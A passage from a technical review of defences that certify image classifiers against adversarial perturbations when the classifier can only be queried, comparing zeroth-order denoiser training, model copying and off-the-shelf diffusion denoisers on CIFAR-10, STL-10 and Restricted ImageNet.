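The rows for ZO-AE-DS use coordinate-wise estimates. ZO-DS on STL-10 uses 576 random directions, so it gets as many perturbed queries as ZO-AE-DS.

On STL-10, ZO-AE-DS beats ZO-DS by 7 points at r = 0 and by 14 to 17 at the positive radii. It is nearly 8 points below FO-DS at r = 0, level with it at r = 0.25, and 5 and 8 points above it at the two larger radii. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the short code may be one reason for the lower accuracy at r = 0. However, FO-AE-DS uses a code of the same length and still does slightly better than FO-DS, which is evidence against this explanation.

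The drop in certified accuracy on STL-10 appears only when estimated gradients replace exact ones. It is about 8 points at every radius, roughly twice the drop on CIFAR-10. The more plausible explanation is the second one Zhang and colleagues offer, that gradient errors do more harm when there are few labelled training images. A defender could, however, add unlabelled photographs. The longer code may also contribute, since the bound on the finite-difference error is 1.7 times as large for 576 numbers as for 192, other things being equal.

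Compression lowers certified accuracy much more on Restricted ImageNet. At r = 0, accuracy falls by 18 points from FO-DS to FO-AE-DS, and by another 7 when estimated gradients replace exact ones. Most of the loss therefore comes from compression, and better gradient estimation could not recover that part. At r = 0.75, estimated gradients account for the larger loss, 10 points compared with 7 from compression.

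Cohen and colleagues explain that certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive for larger images, because a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content becomes unrecognizable. The higher accuracies on Restricted ImageNet therefore do not mean that its certificates are stronger than those for CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a Restricted ImageNet image, changes each value by only about a sixth of a brightness step.

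A longer code would preserve more of the image but require more queries. With a code of 1,152 numbers, one epoch on Restricted ImageNet takes 44 million perturbed queries, compared with 9.6 million on CIFAR-10. Compressing Restricted ImageNet images by only 16 to 1, as on CIFAR-10, would require a code of 9,408 numbers and 362 million queries per epoch.

For small images, the code could probably be even shorter. When Zhang and colleagues halved the CIFAR-10 code to 96 numbers, FO-AE-DS lost 0.4 points at r = 0 and 1.0 to 1.4 points at the positive radii. They tested this only with exact gradients, but a shorter code should, if anything, make gradients easier to estimate.

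One column in the Restricted ImageNet table may also be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues write that ZO-AE-DS clearly outperforms ZO-DS on this dataset, but the table has no ZO-DS column. Instead, it has a second ZO-AE-DS column, for 1,152 random directions, with certified accuracies of 26.93%, 18.40%, 11.67% and 5.53% at the four radii. If the label is right, switching from random directions to coordinate-wise estimates gained 37 points at r = 0, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. That difference is surprising because the relative variance of the random-direction estimate on the code is about 1 for both datasets. The low accuracies would be less surprising for ZO-DS, where that variance would be about 130. The column may therefore show ZO-DS results, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

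### Image reconstruction under attack

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a hidden network that reconstructs images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network recovers each image from a reduced set of measurements, each a weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker can spoil the reconstruction by slightly changing the network's input. This experiment provides no certificates, because they depend on a vote among classes and this network outputs an image.

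The test instead used 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the error while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. The ℓ2 distance limits ranged from 1 to 4. Zhang and colleagues measured root mean square error, where lower is better, and structural similarity, which compares local image patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

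At distance 1, the error of the undefended network rose from 0.112 to 0.346 and its structural similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.42. With ZO-AE-DS, the error was 0.164 and the similarity 0.72, almost exactly the same as with FO-AE-DS. ZO-DS was worse on both measures, at 0.217 and 0.47. At distance 4, ZO-AE-DS had an error of 0.330, against 0.596 without a defence, but its similarity had dropped to 0.34. These figures hold for this one attack only. The defence makes reconstruction worse when there is no attack, raising the error from 0.112 to 0.141 and lowering the similarity from 0.89 to 0.79.

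## Later defences for classifiers that can only be queried

ZO-AE-DS uses billions of queries to fit its denoiser to one hidden classifier. A defender could instead use a better general-purpose denoiser, which needs no training queries. Methods published since 2022 allow a comparison of these options, though only a few of the results use the same type of classifier.

### A U-Net denoiser with extra losses

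Verma and colleagues kept the zeroth-order training but changed the denoiser to a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in several steps and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry fine detail from each shrinking step to the matching enlarging step. There are two versions, ZO-RUDS, which uses random directions and has no autoencoder, and ZO-AE-RUDS, which uses coordinate-wise estimates and has one.

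They also dropped the reconstruction loss and added two terms to the stability loss. One, a cosine term, compares the classifier's outputs for each clean image and its denoised copy. The other, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the outputs for a set of clean images with those for a set of denoised ones. The paper calls the quantities in the MMD term "features". If these come from an inner layer of the classifier, they cannot be obtained through queries alone.

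The table gives certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 as the hidden classifier.

| System | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FO-DS, Zhang and colleagues | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| FO-DS, rerun by Verma and colleagues | 70.80 | 53.31 | 40.89 | 25.90 |
| FO-AE-DS, Zhang and colleagues | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| FO-AE-DS, rerun by Verma and colleagues | 75.92 | 60.54 | 46.45 | 32.19 |
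| ZO-AE-DS, Zhang and colleagues | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| ZO-AE-DS, rerun by Verma and colleagues | 70.90 | 53.45 | 33.21 | 12.45 |
| ZO-RUDS | 77.89 | 58.92 | 38.31 | 21.93 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | 79.87 | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |

ZO-AE-RUDS beats the rerun of ZO-AE-DS by 8 to 11 percentage points, and most of this gain seems to come from the extra losses. With the stability loss alone, ZO-AE-RUDS had certified accuracies of 54.90%, 36.01% and 17.03% at the three positive radii, each within a percentage point of the original ZO-AE-DS. So the U-Net alone added almost nothing to certified accuracy when used with an autoencoder.

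The change is much larger without an autoencoder. ZO-RUDS has a certified accuracy of 58.92% at r = 0.25, compared with 18.12% for a rerun of ZO-DS with the same number of random directions. Verma and colleagues say the U-Net makes the gradient estimates less noisy, and they measured a variance about a third of that with the older denoiser. But the lower variance may only mean that the gradients are smaller, since variance shrinks as gradients do. A U-Net can make training less noisy only if less of the estimation error reaches its parameters, which the paper does not measure.

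Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The reruns of the white-box methods are up to 14 points higher than the 2022 results, while the rerun of ZO-AE-DS is up to 4 points lower. This affects the ranking at r = 0.75, where ZO-AE-RUDS is well ahead of the original FO-DS result but behind the rerun.

The number of queries also has an odd effect on certified accuracy. At r = 0.75, ZO-AE-RUDS has a certified accuracy of 30.23% with 20 queries, 30.22% with 100 and 23.21% with 192, although more queries should give better gradients. Standard accuracy rises as expected, from 63.59% to 79.87%. It is unclear how a coordinate-wise estimate could cover 192 code numbers with 20 queries. The ZO-AE-DS figures for 20 queries are close to those Zhang and colleagues reported for 20 random directions, so the rows may be mislabelled.

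More noise normally lowers standard accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii, as it did for Cohen and colleagues. But when Verma and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5, the certified accuracy of ZO-AE-RUDS at r = 0.75 fell from 23.21% to 13.56%, possibly because the radius formula still used the smaller σ. With this many discrepancies, the size of the improvement is uncertain, though some improvement is likely.

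The gain is larger on STL-10, where ZO-AE-RUDS has a certified accuracy of 57.93% at r = 0.25, compared with 33.41% for the rerun of ZO-AE-DS. But the method does not reduce the number of queries. The published algorithm moves each number in the code both up and down, which takes 384 perturbed queries per CIFAR-10 image instead of 192.

### Training a few denoiser weights without an autoencoder

On Restricted ImageNet, the autoencoder's compression caused most of ZO-AE-DS's loss of accuracy. *DeepZero*, by Chen, Yimeng Zhang, Sijia Liu and colleagues, avoids this loss by leaving out the autoencoder. It estimates the gradient for the denoiser's weights directly, by changing one weight slightly, denoising the images again, querying the classifier and measuring the change in the stability loss. The number of queries therefore depends on how many weights the defender trains, not on the number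 of pixels.

A denoiser has far too many weights to test each one, so they trained only a small part of it:

1. They pre-trained the denoiser for 90 epochs on the reconstruction loss, which takes no queries.
2. They scored each weight by how much removing it would change the gradients during training, estimating the scores from function values, and marked the lowest 95% for removal.
3. Nearly all the remaining weights were in the first and last layers. They therefore left the rest of the denoiser as it was and fine-tuned only the last layer, for 20 epochs, on the stability loss.

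With a ResNet-50 as the hidden classifier, the system had certified accuracies of 86.02%, 76.61%, 61.80% and 43.05% at the four radii. These are 10 to 24 points above ZO-AE-DS and 3 to 7 points below FO-DS. Each gradient estimate used 1,152 queries, as in ZO-AE-DS. If that means 1,152 queries per image, the 20 epochs took about 890 million queries.

These results don't show what the queries contributed, because the paper gives no certified accuracy for the pre-trained denoiser before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed only one layer, with a low learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and fell tenfold every four epochs. Removing the autoencoder is enough to explain most of the lead over ZO-AE-DS, since with exact gradients FO-DS beats FO-AE-DS by 7 to 18 points on the same data. Much of the 76.61% at r = 0.25 may therefore come from the denoiser's pre-training, which did not use the hidden classifier.

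Pre-training also gave poor results in other experiments. Verma and colleagues found that a pre-trained U-Net reached 53.44% at r = 0.25 after fine-tuning, compared with 61.32% for one trained from scratch. Training only the last layer may avoid this problem by keeping the denoiser close to its starting point.

### Copying the classifier

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, used queries to copy the classifier. Their method, DUCD, trains a ResNet-18 to reproduce the hidden classifier's scores and then applies randomized smoothing to the copy. Since the defender owns the copy, they have access to all its gradients and can train it on noisy images.

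With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy of a ResNet-34 reached 93.01% accuracy, compared with 93.15% for the original. When the hidden classifier had been trained on half of the data and the defender used the other half, the copy's accuracy was still within 0.3 points of the original's. Copying with CIFAR-10.1, a slightly different dataset, lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

At r = 0.25, DUCD had a certified accuracy of 76.00%, while a rerun of ZO-AE-DS had 12.92%, little better than the 10% from always predicting the same class. The query budget probably explains ZO-AE-DS's low accuracy. Both methods had 20 million queries, but ZO-AE-DS needs 9.6 million per epoch on CIFAR-10, so it could train for only about two epochs instead of 600. DUCD makes far better use of a small budget, but this comparison doesn't show how it would perform against a fully trained ZO-AE-DS.

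DUCD's 76.00% is not comparable with the original ZO-AE-DS's 54.87% either, because Li and colleagues report 75.41% for ordinary randomized smoothing at this radius, while Cohen and colleagues had 61%. The paper's results for ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, also can't be right if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the region around every image includes a uniformly grey image. The smoothed classifier assigns grey to one class, so only images of that class, about 10% of the test set, can have certified radii above 0.5, but the paper lists 64.54%. The distances are presumably on some other scale, which might also explain the high ℓ2 figures.

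The most useful comparison is within the paper, where applying the same defence to the original classifier with full access gave 77.52% at r = 0.25, only 1.5 points more than defending the copy.

This protects users only if the copy replaces the original classifier. They then get certified predictions from a model that usually agrees with the original. If the original keeps answering users, it is as easy to fool as before. In ZO-AE-DS, by contrast, the original classifier still casts every vote in the smoothed prediction.

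Li and colleagues suggest using the copy as a filter that passes an input to the original only if the copy can certify it. In their test, more than 90% of clean images passed, which shows that the filter is convenient but not that it stops attacks. An adversarial image can fool the original and still pass the filter if the copy classifies it correctly with a large certified radius. The defender would at least have to compare the copy's predicted class with the original's.

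Li and colleagues tested membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. It succeeded about 57% of the time on the original model and 52% on the copy, compared with 50% for random guessing. An owner worried about patient records might welcome this. But if the owner keeps the weights secret because the model is valuable, the copy gives the defender a nearly equivalent model. An attacker could also use the copy's gradients to prepare adversarial examples for the original.

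### An off-the-shelf diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used no training queries. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. During its training, a clean image x turns into

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I),

and α_t gets smaller as the noise level t rises. Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the defender multiplies the noisy image by √α_t and chooses t so that the noise matches:

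σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5. The defender then needs α_t = 0.8 and multiplies the noisy image by about 0.89. The model denoises the image in one pass, and the classifier's prediction for the result counts as one vote.

A single pass works better here than the repeated passes used to generate a picture from scratch, because each extra step adds fresh noise and can add details that were not in the original. A deterministic sampler without this extra noise did improve the results. At σ = 0.25, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 81.3% to 85.0%, but it needed 35 passes per image.

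Carlini and colleagues also tested why a diffusion model beats a conventional denoiser. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and kept the classifier fixed. At σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 79.0% of denoised images when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level, and on 85.5% when it was trained on the full range. At σ = 0.5, the figures were 60.1% and 72.3%. These gains did not depend on the stability loss or the classifier's gradients.

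Their best certified accuracy at r = 0.25 without retraining the classifier was 76.7%, 22 points higher than ZO-AE-DS. Much of that lead comes from the classifier, a vision transformer (ViT) pre-trained on a larger image collection, with 97.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With the same denoiser, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 70.6% certified accuracy.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tested the same diffusion model with a ResNet-110, the architecture Zhang and colleagues had used. The table compares the results at σ = 0.25, assuming Verma and colleagues' label for their main experiment is correct.

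| System | Hidden classifier | Training queries | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS | ResNet-110 | Billions | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | ResNet-110 | Billions | 79.87 | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |
| Diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110 | None | 78.4 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 26.4 |
| Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues | Wide-ResNet | None | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 |
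| Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues | ViT | None | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 |

With a ResNet-110, the diffusion model scores 6 to 10 points higher than ZO-AE-DS and roughly the same as ZO-AE-RUDS. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their percentages have a standard error of about two points. The lead over ZO-AE-DS is probably real, but the difference from ZO-AE-RUDS is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The ResNet-110 weights may also differ between the methods. At r = 0.25, about 15 points of the 22-point gap between ZO-AE-DS and the ViT result come from the choice of classifier, and about 7 from the denoiser.

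So on CIFAR-10, training a denoiser with billions of queries has shown no benefit over using a better general denoiser. The diffusion model did not need extra images either, since it was trained only on CIFAR-10. However, it makes prediction require more computation. It has 50 million parameters, and together with the ViT it processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 votes for one image take about two minutes. For specialized images such as brain scans, there may be no suitable diffusion model, in which case the defender would have to train one.

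### Errors that a general denoiser leaves behind

A diffusion model does not know which details a particular classifier relies on. Hedayatnia and colleagues derive the error in its output from the noise it fails to identify. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the model's estimate, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

With more noise, the same error in ε̂ moves the denoised image further from the original. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ, both in ℓ2 and on a measure of visual similarity. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, which Hedayatnia and colleagues call covariate shift.

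Their remedy is to train the classifier on the denoiser errors that most hurt classification. They start with random noise, follow the gradient of the classification loss through the classifier and the denoiser to find noise that increases the loss, and then update the classifier's weights on the resulting denoised image. This requires exact gradients and permission to change the classifier, so a defender limited to queries cannot use it.

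The results show how much there is to gain from matching the classifier to the denoiser:

| ResNet-110 with diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier unchanged | 78.4 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images | 79.0 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst mistakes | 76.4 | 69.0 | 59.8 | 47.2 |

Fine-tuning gains about 8 points at r = 0.25 and 17 to 21 at r = 0.75. The stability loss addresses the same mismatch by changing the denoiser instead of the classifier. Training queries could still be worthwhile here, because a defender could start with a diffusion model and use them to adapt it to the hidden classifier.

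Verma and colleagues ran the closest test, using a diffusion model as the denoiser in their query-based training. It did better than the other older denoisers but worse than their U-Net, and they suspect that repeatedly adding noise made the training unstable. They did not compare it with the same diffusion model before this training. Coordinate-wise estimates on the full image would require too many queries, while an autoencoder would lose some of the detail that the diffusion model restores. Training only a few weights, as in *DeepZero*, might require fewer queries.

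The highest certified accuracies also come from systems that retrain the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% at r = 0.25 and 65.5% at r = 0.50 by fine-tuning their ViT on denoised images. At larger radii, Hedayatnia and colleagues did better with a ResNet-110 and σ = 0.5, reaching 54.6% at r = 0.75 and 46.6% at r = 1.0. On ImageNet, their training raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 62% to 74%, though they tested only 100 images. Carlini and colleagues had reached 71.1% on 1,000 images with a larger classifier, without retraining it.

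Query-based training may also become harder as services adopt defences against query attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) studies a defence against attackers who estimate gradients from class scores, which would probably disrupt a defender's training too. Using an off-the-shelf diffusion model avoids this problem, because the vote needs only the classifier's top label for each noisy copy.
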